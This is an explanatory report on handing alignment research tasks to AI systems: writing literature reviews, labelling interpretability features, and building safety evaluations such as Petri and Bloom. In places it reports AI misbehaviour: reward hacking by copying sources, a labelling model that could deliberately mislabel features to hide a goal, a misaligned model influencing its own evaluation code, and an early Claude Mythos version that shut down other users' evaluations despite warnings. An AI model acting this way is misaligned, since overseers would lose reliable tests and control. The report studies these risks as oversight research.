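A working link may lead to a page that does not support the sentence citing it. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to write cited reports on research questions. A program fetched each cited page, and an AI judge decided whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the specific claim citing it. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent of pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39 to 77 percent of the claims.

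The models' sources supported a smaller share of their claims when they searched more. When GPT-5.4 could make only two tool calls, its sources supported 79 percent of its claims, and with 150 calls they supported 17 percent. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figure fell from 80 to 58 percent. The share of claims that were false is probably lower than the share that failed, because the judge failed a claim if the cited page did not mention it, and the program applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. A true sentence could therefore fail because its citation was in the wrong place.

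In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for the step at which such errors arise. They studied three open-source systems in which some agents summarise web pages, others turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. For a sample of sentences, they checked whether each agent's text followed from the material it received and kept the right citations.

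Agents that condensed one document at a time made mistakes in 1 to 15 percent of sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, an agent that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62 percent of sentences, and the agent that wrote research notes made them in 71 percent. These figures include missing and incomplete citations as well as false statements. Most errors in AI-Q's final reports began with the orchestrator, and about 31 percent of the orchestrator's errors were claims its material did not support.

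A separate human check also suggests that models handle single papers fairly well. In *SciZoom* (2026), two annotators compared 223 AI-written statements of papers' contributions with the papers themselves. They judged 91.7 percent fully supported and none wholly unsupported. But the agents struggle to combine sources, which is the main purpose of a review.

To catch an unsupported claim, someone has to open the source and find the passage. At four minutes per claim, checking a review with 150 cited claims would take ten hours. This is quicker if the system attaches the passage, as DR Tulu does. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) presents DR Tulu as a continuation of OpenScholar, which Ai2 built with the University of Washington.

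Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) report in *DR Tulu* that their system scored 88.3 on a test of scientific synthesis that includes citation quality, against 79.6 for OpenAI's Deep Research. Each answer cost about a fifth of a cent, compared with $1.80 for Deep Research. They note that a model can raise its citation score by copying its sources word for word, a form of reward hacking that their training method tries to penalise. A high citation score therefore does not guarantee that a system has combined its sources usefully.

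### Broader claims and missing caveats

A sentence can cite the right paper and still claim too much. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three signs of a broader conclusion:

- a claim about a whole category, where the study described a specific or quantified group
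- a present-tense claim about a result that the study reported in the past tense
- a recommendation where the study only described a result

One study found that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The summary omitted the doses, the placebo comparison and the 26-week duration, and added a safety claim that was not in the study's conclusion.

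Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. The table gives the percentage of summaries that contained one, first after a plain request and then after a request that included an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
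| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more common for every model in the table except Claude, and nearly doubled the odds of one across the study. No Claude model's summaries differed significantly from the original abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries of full medical articles by several GPT models and DeepSeek with expert summaries of the same articles. The AI summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a generalised conclusion.

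These models are now old, so the results cannot be used as an error rate for today's research agents. The test also did not measure whether the broader claims were true, and a change of tense is often harmless. Such changes matter more in alignment research, where a result may depend on the size of the model. "The method reduced sycophancy in a two-billion-parameter model" can easily become "the method reduces sycophancy", and a developer may then rely on the method for a model hundreds of times larger.

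Comparing a sentence with the source's abstract takes a minute or two and will catch most changes of scope. Finding a missing caveat can take an hour, because it may appear only in the source's appendix, as the August study's losses in instruction-following did.

### Papers the review leaves out

Checking every citation in a review won't reveal the relevant papers it omits, and test scores may not either. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) describes a benchmark whose "citation recall" covers only sentences that already have citations, so a review could score perfectly on it even if it omits half the relevant papers.

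Other tests compare a review's references with a list of papers for the topic. *SurveyGraph* (2026) applied such a test to surveys from an earlier system, SurveyForge. On one topic, 86 percent of the references were on the list, but on another only 44 percent were. Even this test doesn't measure how many of the important papers the system found, so a survey with ten references, all on a list of 200, would score 100 percent.

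The papers that a literature review misses often follow a pattern. *IdeaTaste* (2026) used the reference lists of published surveys to test two ways of collecting papers on code generation. Keyword search found only a small fraction of the references that following citations did, because much of the work a field builds on does not use the field's name. Of the four fields in the study, coverage was lowest for research on automating research, where many of the references were from 2026. A preprint a few weeks old has few citations and may not be in any index.

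The surest way to find sources missing from a review is to build a second list without looking at the first, or to ask a specialist what was left out. Either can take hours or days, and the specialist may miss the same sources as the agent.

### Papers that agree because they share an assumption

A review can mislead readers even when every sentence in it is accurate, and this kind of distortion can be the hardest to catch. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model is not scheming, but all assume the same theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten may be invalid. A review that reports "ten studies found no scheming" would describe each study correctly but leave readers far too confident that the model is not scheming.

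Anthropic's April and August studies are a milder case. They share two authors, and in both, Claude agents worked to raise a score. A review could fairly cite both as evidence that agents can improve alignment measures, but they are not independent confirmations.

To find such links, a reviewer has to list each paper's models, data, methods and assumptions, and work out which conclusions would be wrong if a shared one were flawed. This takes days of expert work for a large review, and reviewers can't list assumptions they haven't noticed. Bowkis and colleagues point out that AI agents with the same weights and training data add another link between papers. If agents wrote the studies and a copy of the same model reviews them, the copy may make the same assumption they did and fail to mention it.

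### Why alignment literature is harder to review

Much of the alignment literature is published outside journals and conferences. The references in Bowkis and colleagues' paper include forum posts, company blogs, a personal essay and a podcast. One of the reward-hacking benchmarks in the August study came from a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. A system that searches only academic papers will miss this work. If it searches the whole web, it has to judge which posts deserve weight without peer review.

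Researchers also use the same words differently. Bowkis and colleagues note that some definitions of scheming, including one of Carlsmith's, are narrower than their own and cover only models that behave well in training in order to gain power later. A review that puts rates of "scheming" from several papers in one table may be comparing different behaviours.

When a tentative result hasn't been replicated, reviews that copy one another can end up presenting it as fact. Web pages also change, and an agent that found the first version of the August study would repeat the word "reliably" from that version.

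### The survey that every agent read

In the August study, four "librarian" agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 divided up the literature for each alignment failure. One covered general methods of safety training, and another covered methods for the particular failure. A third covered why the failure arises and how researchers measure it, including the weaknesses of the usual measures. The fourth covered recent work in neighbouring areas.

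Each librarian searched the web, read papers and wrote one entry per method, explaining its main idea, when it should help and how to reproduce it. The librarians read one another's entries first to avoid repetition. This saved work, but it also made it unlikely that a second librarian would search the same area and notice what the first had missed.

Suppose the librarian for sycophancy missed a promising method because its inventors described it as a way to make models "consistent" and never used the word sycophancy. The five research agents working on sycophancy reread the survey before each new proposal, because every attempt began in a fresh session, and none of them would find the method there. They also read one another's results and tended to build on whatever already scored well, so the missing method would fall further behind with each round.

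The agents' written proposals could then make the gap in the survey look like a consensus. Each proposal had to cite at least five works, and agents would naturally take many of these from the survey. The AI monitors had no reason to look for missing literature. Someone reading the winning proposals would see the same few approaches cited repeatedly.

The agents' choices were very narrow. Chen and colleagues report that 98 percent of the methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and that 95 percent of those for power seeking used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. They attribute this narrowness to the dominant literature. Their diversity measure might not reveal a missing approach, because an AI agent also drew up its list of method types from a literature review.

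The agents could look beyond the survey by searching the web before each proposal and sharing what they found with the others. But Chen and colleagues detected no loss when they cut off internet access in a test on sycophancy, whereas removing the literature review reduced the share of the gap closed from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. Each condition was run only once, so these results are only suggestive, but they fit with the agents relying on the survey and gaining little from their own searches. *DeepSurvey* also found that the choice of survey affected how well a coding agent performed when it had no other literature to read.

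An entry that a research agent added during a run shows how claims can also become broader. It summarises recent work on preserving a model's general abilities while training it to behave differently. In the abridged version that Chen and colleagues print, the entry states the finding in the present tense, gives no effect sizes, and recommends the technique for a model of about two billion parameters as "a cheap, literature-supported way to buy back capability margin". The advice may be right, but the entry has the features that Peters and Chin-Yee counted, and every other agent could read it as established.

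In this study, the harm from a missing method was small. The agents might settle for a worse fix, but the benchmarks would still show how well it worked. An omission by the librarian who covered measurement could do more damage. If the survey left out a paper showing that a benchmark rewards evasive answers, the agents might train models to be evasive, and the models' scores would rise.

### Checking and condensing reviews

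Claim-by-claim checks work best when the system keeps the original passages. Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator not to use uncited information, and gave it source excerpts instead of another agent's notes. The share of claims with adequate citations rose by a modest 5 percent, with no loss of quality. Automated checking still has gaps, and *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that traces a claim through its citation and the cited passage to the reliability of the source.

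People can check a sample of the claims, as long as they choose it at random themselves. A reader who checks a dozen claims and finds no errors can be 95 percent confident only that the error rate is below about 22 percent. If thirty claims have no errors, that limit falls to about 10 percent. Any claim that a high-stakes decision depends on needs its own check, even if the sample had no errors.

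To check for omissions, developers could ask models from different companies to review the same literature separately. They could then use the overlap to estimate roughly how many papers both reviews missed, as ecologists do when counting animals. If one review finds 40 relevant papers, the other finds 50 and 25 appear in both, the estimated total is 40 × 50 / 25 = 80. Together the reviews found 65, so about 15 are probably missing. The estimate assumes that the searches are independent. If both models favour famous papers, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. A second review takes few resources compared with the experiments that depend on it, but two models can still share an assumption from the papers they both read.

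Bowkis and colleagues propose a different approach, called compactification. One agent would turn a large body of research into a few new research outputs, and a second agent would try to predict the original papers' conclusions from these alone. More accurate predictions would earn a higher score, which developers could train agents to raise. People would then have far less to read, and a safety assessment would have fewer connected pieces of evidence to combine.

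The proposal is attractive because it gives a fuzzy task a score, but Bowkis and colleagues offer it as an idea for future research and report no trial. The score would also reward faithfulness to the papers even when they are wrong. If 100 papers share a false assumption, the best condensed version will predict all 100 mistaken conclusions.

A condensed version could also score well while omitting rare but important findings. Suppose 95 papers report that a safety method works and five report that it fails on the largest models. A version that mentions only the successes could still predict 95 percent of the conclusions, but a developer about to train a larger model most needs to know about the five failures. The score would need to give such exceptions extra weight, and someone would have to decide which ones deserve it.

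Writing a literature review requires less access than almost any other research task, and a review is easy to reverse until someone acts on it. After that, withdrawing it does not change which experiments people chose or failed to consider because of it. Ease of checking varies most, depending on the type of error. Software can find invented references and a patient reader can find unsupported claims, but even specialists may overlook a missing paper or a shared assumption.

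Developers can reasonably delegate the searching, the summaries of single papers and a first draft to AI now. They should record which projects rely on each review, so that they can trace the effects of a correction. When a review will guide a whole research programme or support a decision to release a model, people who know the field should read the key papers themselves and judge how far the papers really agree.

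## Labelling the internal features of models

In 2023, interpretability researchers began handing some of the inspection of large language models to AI, because nobody has time to inspect every part of one. By contrast, a specialist with enough time can read every paper behind a literature review.

A language model contains layers of simple units called neurons. For each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model processes, every neuron produces a number called its activation. The neuron "fires" when that number is above zero. To find out what a neuron responds to, a researcher can collect the passages on which it fires most strongly and look for what they have in common. That shared feature, such as "names of months", becomes the neuron's label.

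This works badly for most neurons, because they fire in several unrelated contexts. Many researchers now label features instead, which they extract with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on a larger model's activations. Its encoder turns the activations at one point in the model, x, into a much longer list of numbers, f, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from f. Each entry in f is a feature. *SAGE* (2025), which presents an agent for explaining features, gives the quantity that training minimises as

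‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

where x̂ is the rebuilt version of x. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, with weight λ, penalises activity in f and so pushes most features to zero. In the autoencoders that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) studied in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, fewer than 60 features were active at a time. A feature that fires so rarely is more likely than a neuron to match one recognisable concept.

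One of these autoencoders had 131,000 features for a single layer of Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model from Google with dozens of layers. At five minutes per label, labelling a million features would take one person about 83,000 hours, or more than 40 working years.

### Explain, simulate and score

In May 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2, a much older model. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, set out three steps:

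1. GPT-4 reads passages marked with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 uses only this description to predict the neuron's activation on each token in a set of passages.
3. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

OpenAI presented the work as a step towards automating alignment research in a summary published under the same title. Leike was one of the researchers. The vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly, and people still wrote better ones. Over 1,000 neurons received a description that scored at least 0.8, but most of those neurons were not very interesting.

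Even a score that high doesn't show that a description is right, because so much depends on the choice of passages. OpenAI used ten per neuron, five on which it fired most strongly and five chosen at random. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". With some invented activations, the test might look like this:

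| Passages | Real activations | Predicted from the label |
|---|---|---|
| Five containing "2000" | 10, 9, 8, 8, 7 | 10 for each |
| Five chosen at random | 0 for each | 0 for each |

The correlation is 0.99. The mistake can show up only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in 1,000 does, there is about a 0.5 percent chance of finding one among five. The same label would be wrong half the time on ten sentences containing "2000" and ten containing "2001".

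Huang and colleagues ran stricter tests of this kind on 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8. On average, a neuron fired on only 64 percent of the test phrases that fitted its label, and the label covered only half of the phrases that made the neuron fire. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Among these 300 labels, a higher score from OpenAI's method did not predict a better result.

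They also tested whether the neurons affected the model's output as their labels suggested. GPT-2 completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, giving it the activation it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks, changing the neurons selected using GPT-4's labels had about as much effect as changing randomly chosen neurons. Neurons that the researchers chose by a simple correlation with the relevant words had much larger effects, so better candidates existed. OpenAI had warned that its labels described only a correlation with the input, not a neuron's effect on the rest of the computation.

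### Cheaper scores and their blind spots

Labelling millions of features required a scoring method that used less compute. In what Paulo and colleagues call detection, the scoring model reads a label and a passage and judges whether the feature fires anywhere in that passage, instead of predicting a number for every token as before. In a variant called fuzzing, some words in the passage are highlighted, and the model judges whether the feature fires on those words.

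Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each would cost about $590 by detection and between $3,600 and $18,700 by simulation, using the same scoring model. The cheaper methods agreed with human ratings about as well as simulation did. Writing the labels cost far less, at $200 for a million features, so most of the expense is in checking them. The same was true in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), where 540 labels cost about $5 to write and $45 to score.

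A label's detection score depends on the mix of passages used to test it. Paulo and colleagues compared labelling methods using 100 passages on which each feature fired and 100 on which it did not. Suppose a feature fires in one passage out of 10,000, and its label fits all of those passages plus 1 percent of the others. On an equal mix, the label is correct for 99.5 percent of passages. But in a million ordinary passages, the label fits the 100 on which the feature fires and about 10,000 on which the feature does not.

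Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, found that many scoring methods do not reliably detect labels that are too broad or too narrow. They took correct labels and either dropped half of the inputs each one covered or added an equal number of wrong ones. A sound score should fall in both cases, but only five of the 18 they tested did so reliably. Accuracy on a balanced mix and correlation on OpenAI's mix of top and random passages often failed to fall when a label became too broad. Correlation passed both tests when they drew passages at random from the whole dataset, but rare features require a very large sample. Finding 100 passages on which the feature above fires would take about a million random ones.

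A good score is also weak evidence that a feature matters to how the model works. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, labels for features from these models scored about as well as labels for features from trained models. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results against a random model.

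### Agents that run their own experiments

Some features are easier to label by their effects than by what makes them fire. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes Gemma 2 9B write words associated with reputation, although the passages that make it fire have no simple description. The agent in *From Input to Output* (2026) therefore starts with hypotheses about what makes a feature fire, what the feature does to the output and how the two are related. It tests these by trying new passages or changing the feature's strength while the model is writing, then revises whichever hypothesis did badly.

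*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) found that letting an agent choose its own experiments did not consistently improve its labels. The study looked at circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a task together. One circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". For each component, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 proposed several hypotheses, chose experiments to distinguish between them, read the results and repeated the process, using 14 tool calls on average. In the comparison method, the same model had one attempt at a label, based on a fixed set of results. Across six circuits from published research, both methods agreed fairly well with the human experts' labels.

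Agreement with experts was a poor test. When the researchers asked Claude about the Mary-and-John circuit, it recited the published findings, including the positions of individual components, without running an experiment. It had not mentioned recognising the task during its analysis. The researchers then mixed random noise into the experimental results. Claude's performance dropped sharply once noise made up more than about 70 percent of the mixture, so it was using the evidence, but memory may have helped when there was less noise.

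The experts' labels were also questionable. Earlier researchers had described one component as attending to the previous token, but across 150 new passages it attended most to that token only 42 percent of the time. An agent that noticed this would lose marks for disagreeing with the published label.

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that does not need an expert's answer for comparison. If two components do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. On this measure, the experts' groupings scored better than the agent's did on average on all five circuits tested. The test can show that an agent has grouped components badly, but not whether it has described a group's job correctly.

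### Models that put activations into words

Other researchers train a language model to read activations directly, without labelling individual features. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models that take another model's activations as input, along with a question such as whether the text has a positive sentiment. These oracles are convenient, but *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists hallucination and vagueness among their faults. Better training brought only marginal gains in capability.

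An oracle's answer also comes without any measure of confidence. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, got the most useful confidence estimates by listing the possible answers in advance and having the oracle score each one, but an auditor looking for an unknown problem has no such list. If an oracle doesn't mention a concept, the concept may still be present in the activations, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes.

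In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that needs no questions or correct answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to turn an activation into a paragraph, and another to turn the paragraph back into the activation. They gave higher rewards for closer reconstructions.

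The resulting descriptions helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. They suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker long before it replied. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

The descriptions also made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about a passage's general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often true. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that, on other models, unsupported details increased during training, though a different training objective curbed the growth. *Evaluating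 and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reported a reduction in false claims, but found that prolonged training can make the descriptions worse for some auditing tasks.

The training objective may explain why false claims persist. It rewards descriptions that distinguish one activation from another, which a description can do while getting details wrong. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a monitor model had to pick out the true description of an activation. It chose correctly in all 320 comparisons where the alternative described a different activation. When the alternative was a fluent version of the same description with one to four claims falsified, it chose correctly only 56 to 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

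Researchers have also trained models to report on their own behaviour and inner workings. The interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends using these reports as hypotheses to test with other methods. It says self-reports alone cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective.

### Browsing a model and ruling out a hidden goal

In most uses, a wrong label does little harm. A researcher who wants to know why a model flatters its users might search the labels for "agreement" and turn down 20 of the matching features, one at a time, to see whether the flattery changes. If three are mislabelled, turning them down doesn't affect the flattery, and she loses an hour.

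Errors in the same labels could do far more harm if the labels are used as evidence that a model is safe to release. A developer might search a million labels for words such as "deception" and find no matching feature active during testing. If the relevant feature is mislabelled "formal business writing", the search will miss it, and nobody will reread the labels that didn't match. A labelling model could also mislabel a feature on purpose. In either case, the error might go unnoticed until users encountered the deceptive behaviour.

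The relevant feature may not exist. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that graded it. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. Features can also fire too rarely to be labelled. In Paulo and colleagues' sample of ten million tokens, an average of 15 percent of the features in the 131,000-feature autoencoders never fired, which left no passages to base labels on. With text closer to the training data, the share fell to 1 percent.

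Barez and colleagues suggest that experts review a random sample of labels, for instance 5 percent, without knowing which ones have already passed other checks. For a million labels, that means 50,000 reviews, which would take more than 4,000 hours at five minutes each. A random sample of 400 is enough to estimate the overall error rate to within about five percentage points. But if only ten features relate to a hidden goal and all ten have wrong labels, even the 5 percent sample has a 60 percent chance of including none of them. Developers could improve the odds by also reviewing the features that are most active when a model makes important choices, regardless of their labels.

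Intervening on a feature gives stronger evidence about its label than correlation alone. For example, researchers can turn up a feature labelled "reputation" and check whether the model writes about reputation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar with a whole activation. When Claude was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", they edited the description of its activation to refer to a mouse, converted the difference back into numbers and added it to the model. This steered the rhyme as intended about half the time. Such tests can support a label, but they can't rule out that another feature serves a hidden goal.

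All these methods require someone to run the model and record its activations, which outsiders can do only if they have the weights or the developer's help. The labelling agent may need much less access. In OpenAI's method, GPT-4 worked only from text and numbers, and a separate program ran the experiments that Haklay and colleagues' agent requested. A developer could use the same arrangement to keep an unreleased model's weights away from the agent. Natural language autoencoders require more access because both of their parts start as copies of the model under study.

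Labelling is easy to reverse as long as people use the labels only to decide what to investigate, but it becomes hard to reverse once a model's release depends on them. A person can check one label well with varied passages and an intervention, but can only check the average accuracy of a million labels, which doesn't rule out a rare danger. The agent's access is manageable if it works through a restricted set of tools. Developers can therefore delegate labelling for exploration now. They should test any individual label that supports a safety claim, and should not treat a search that finds no suspicious labels as evidence that a model has no hidden goal.

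## Building the safety evaluations that models must pass

Safety evaluations test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving users. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to add, so a mistake in an evaluation can do far more harm than a wrong label on one internal feature, which usually wastes an hour of a researcher's time. Language models have been writing test questions since 2022. With current tools they can write, run and grade a whole evaluation once a person has described what to look for.

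### Five steps from question to verdict

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model hides its mistakes from users. The table divides the work into steps, using a scenario in which the model has accidentally deleted a user's file.

| Step | Crisp part | Fuzzy part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to measure | Almost none | Deciding what counts as hiding a mistake |
| Writing scenarios | Including a mistake and a user who asks about it | Making the situations realistic and varied |
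| Writing the grader | Checking whether the reply mentions the file | Judging a reply such as "some data may need restoring" |
| Running the test | Giving each model the same prompts and saving the replies | Choosing the tools, time limit and settings |
| Interpreting the score | Calculating the rate and its margin of error | Deciding whether three lies in 1,000 conversations are acceptable |

Running the test takes judgment, because the choice of settings can change the result. Anthropic gives an example in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), the testing report released with the model. In one automated evaluation, the model did more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) as with the standard one. A developer who tests for a dangerous ability with a poor scaffold will underestimate the danger.

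The same card shows how much judgement can go into interpreting a score. Anthropic wanted to rule out that Opus 4.6 could fully replace an entry-level researcher. Benchmark scores below certain thresholds would have ruled this out, but the model had roughly reached those thresholds. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do the whole job.

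Bowkis and colleagues count evaluation design as part of the empirical work that agents would do early in an automated research programme, with people setting the targets. Some researchers would class it as conceptual research instead, because parts of it are fuzzy.

### Model-written questions

In December 2022, Anthropic published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, by Perez and colleagues. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, its method generates evaluations with far less effort, and the study used more than 150 of them. One published dataset has 24,500 multiple-choice questions about risky tendencies, in 16 categories. People wrote roughly a third of the questions and language models wrote the rest, with crowd workers checking a sample. One question is whether the model will ever be advanced enough to check its own code without human help.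 The answer "Of course, let's start doing that today" counts as power-seeking.

*Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* (2024) compared human-written and model-written evaluation questions. If both measured the same tendency, a model should get similar scores on each. In the power-seeking category, Claude 3 Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25 percent of the human-written questions and 88 percent of the model-written ones. Its average gap across the 16 categories was 23 percentage points, and GPT-3.5's was 14.

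At least one of the two sets must have been measuring something other than power-seeking, and it may have been the human-written one. Both sets contained errors such as missing answer choices, hints in the answers and wrong answer keys. Using a detailed scoring guide, GPT-4o mini gave the model-written questions an average of 8.1 out of 10 and the human-written ones 7.2. A newer model wrote replacement questions that narrowed the gap between results on the two sets to 2 or 3 points, but only after the researchers had told it which topics the human-written questions covered, so the closer agreement doesn't show that either set covers power-seeking well.

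### How Petri and Bloom work

Multiple-choice questions show how a model describes itself, which may differ from how it behaves. Anthropic's newer tools put the model in a simulated situation. Petri, released in October 2025, starts from a seed instruction, which briefly describes a scenario and what to probe. An "auditor" model plays the user, invents tools and supplies their results. It can roll the conversation back and try another approach. A "judge" model then scores the transcript for deception, sycophancy and other traits. Anthropic notes that without such tools, researchers build the environments, run the models and read the transcripts themselves.

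The *Petri* launch post reported tests of 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more. With two auditors, the 181 instructions produced 362 transcripts for each model tested, and three judges scored each transcript. Petri 3.0, released in May 2026, separates the auditor from the model under test so that users can adapt either one. Anthropic also handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see the results as independent of any AI company.

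Petri explores many behaviours, while its companion, Bloom, measures one in depth. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages:

1. An agent reads a description of the behaviour, with any example transcripts, and works out what to look for.
2. It writes detailed scenarios meant to bring the behaviour out.
3. An agent plays out each scenario with the target, simulating the user and the tools.
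4. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and another model summarises the whole set.

Bloom's main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. Bloom now runs on Petri's framework. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* offers 20 ready-made behaviours, and its judge also scores how realistic each scenario was and how aware the target seemed of being tested.

Gupta and colleagues checked Bloom's judge against 40 transcripts that they had scored by hand. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to their ranking, with a correlation of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was next at 0.75. Both had an advantage, because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by correcting these models' earlier mistakes. The 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviours, or about three each, so the correlation is weak evidence of how well the judge handles any one behaviour.

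They also gave ten models secret instructions to behave oddly and compared each with the same model without the instructions. Bloom clearly separated nine of the ten pairs. The exception was self-promotion, where the researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one.

Bloom's results depend heavily on which models run the evaluation. One planted quirk made the target increasingly peppy during a conversation. When GPT-5 played the user, the altered and ordinary models' scores differed by only about one point out of ten, compared with about six when other models played the user. A team using GPT-5 alone might have concluded that the quirk was barely present. Changing how much the evaluating model reasoned also reordered several of the Claude models in a test of self-preference, although Sonnet 4.5 was always the least biased.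 Gupta and colleagues add that Bloom is less suitable for checking whether code or mathematics is correct, and that simulated tools cannot reveal behaviour that depends on real consequences.

Small engineering decisions can also affect an evaluation's results. According to Meridian Labs, since version 3.0.6 a Petri audit no longer crashes if the judge refuses to score a transcript. It keeps the transcript and records no score. This is sensible, but if judges refuse mostly when a transcript is shocking, the average of the remaining scores will make the target model look safer than it is.

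### Claude Opus 4.6 and its own tests

In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic says it used the model extensively, through its coding agent Claude Code, to "debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyze results, and fix issues". Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model could influence the systems meant to measure its capabilities, and warns that teams working quickly may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

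A debugging change can alter an evaluation's verdict without any bad intent. Suppose a test of a dangerous ability has 100 tasks, and the model solves 45, fails 25 and runs out of time on 30. The timeouts crash the scoring script. If the AI agent fixing the script counts the timeouts as failures, the score is 45 percent. If it drops them, the score is 45 out of 70, or 64 percent. With a danger threshold of 50 percent, only the second fix would lead to stronger safeguards. Either fix would run without errors, and a tired engineer might approve it as a routine repair.

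Anthropic judged that the risk from Opus 4.6 was not significant, for two reasons. It thinks its current training methods are unlikely to produce models with dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is weaker if the model helped repair the tests for those goals, but the passage doesn't specify which evaluations the model worked on. Neither reason covers honest mistakes like the one above.

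OpenAI has also adopted this practice. In the same month, it said in its launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, that the team had used early versions of the model to debug its training and "diagnose test results and evaluations". OpenAI presented this as evidence of the model's usefulness and raised no concern in the passage about the tests' integrity.

An incident with a later model shows the risk of giving a model access to evaluation jobs. According to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (April 2026), a researcher asked an early version of the model to stop one evaluation that was no longer useful. The model shut down all similar evaluations that any user was running, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic classed this as recklessness, without implying anything about the model's reasoning. Other researchers lost costly runs, but they would have noticed this at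 once, whereas few people would notice if a model changed a line in a scoring script.

*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, an outside commentary, objects more broadly that most of the card consists of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision, and that outside testers had only days to do their work. Handing this work to AI saves the most time when a release is close, when people have the least time to check it.

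### Blind spots that builder and target share

An evaluation can find a fault only if its scenarios bring it out and its grader recognises it. If the same model writes the scenarios, responds to them and grades the responses, one misunderstanding can affect all three steps. For example, a model that treats praise for a user's bad business plan as mere politeness may not write scenarios that test for that kind of flattery, and may not mark it down if it appears.

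Suppose the target model misbehaves in 20 kinds of situation, and the model building the test overlooks a tenth of all the kinds that matter. The test will miss about two of the 20 if the builder's oversights are unrelated to the target's failures, but it could miss all 20 if they have the same cause. Shared weights and training data could create such a link, just as they can link errors in papers written by copies of one model, but nobody has measured how large this effect is for safety evaluations.

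### Graders that favour their own family

Bias in grading is easier to measure. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of open-weight models judge one another's answers in pairs, making 9,312 judgements. To test for bias, they kept the answers the same and changed the judge, since a judge from a strong family may prefer its own family's answers simply because they are better.

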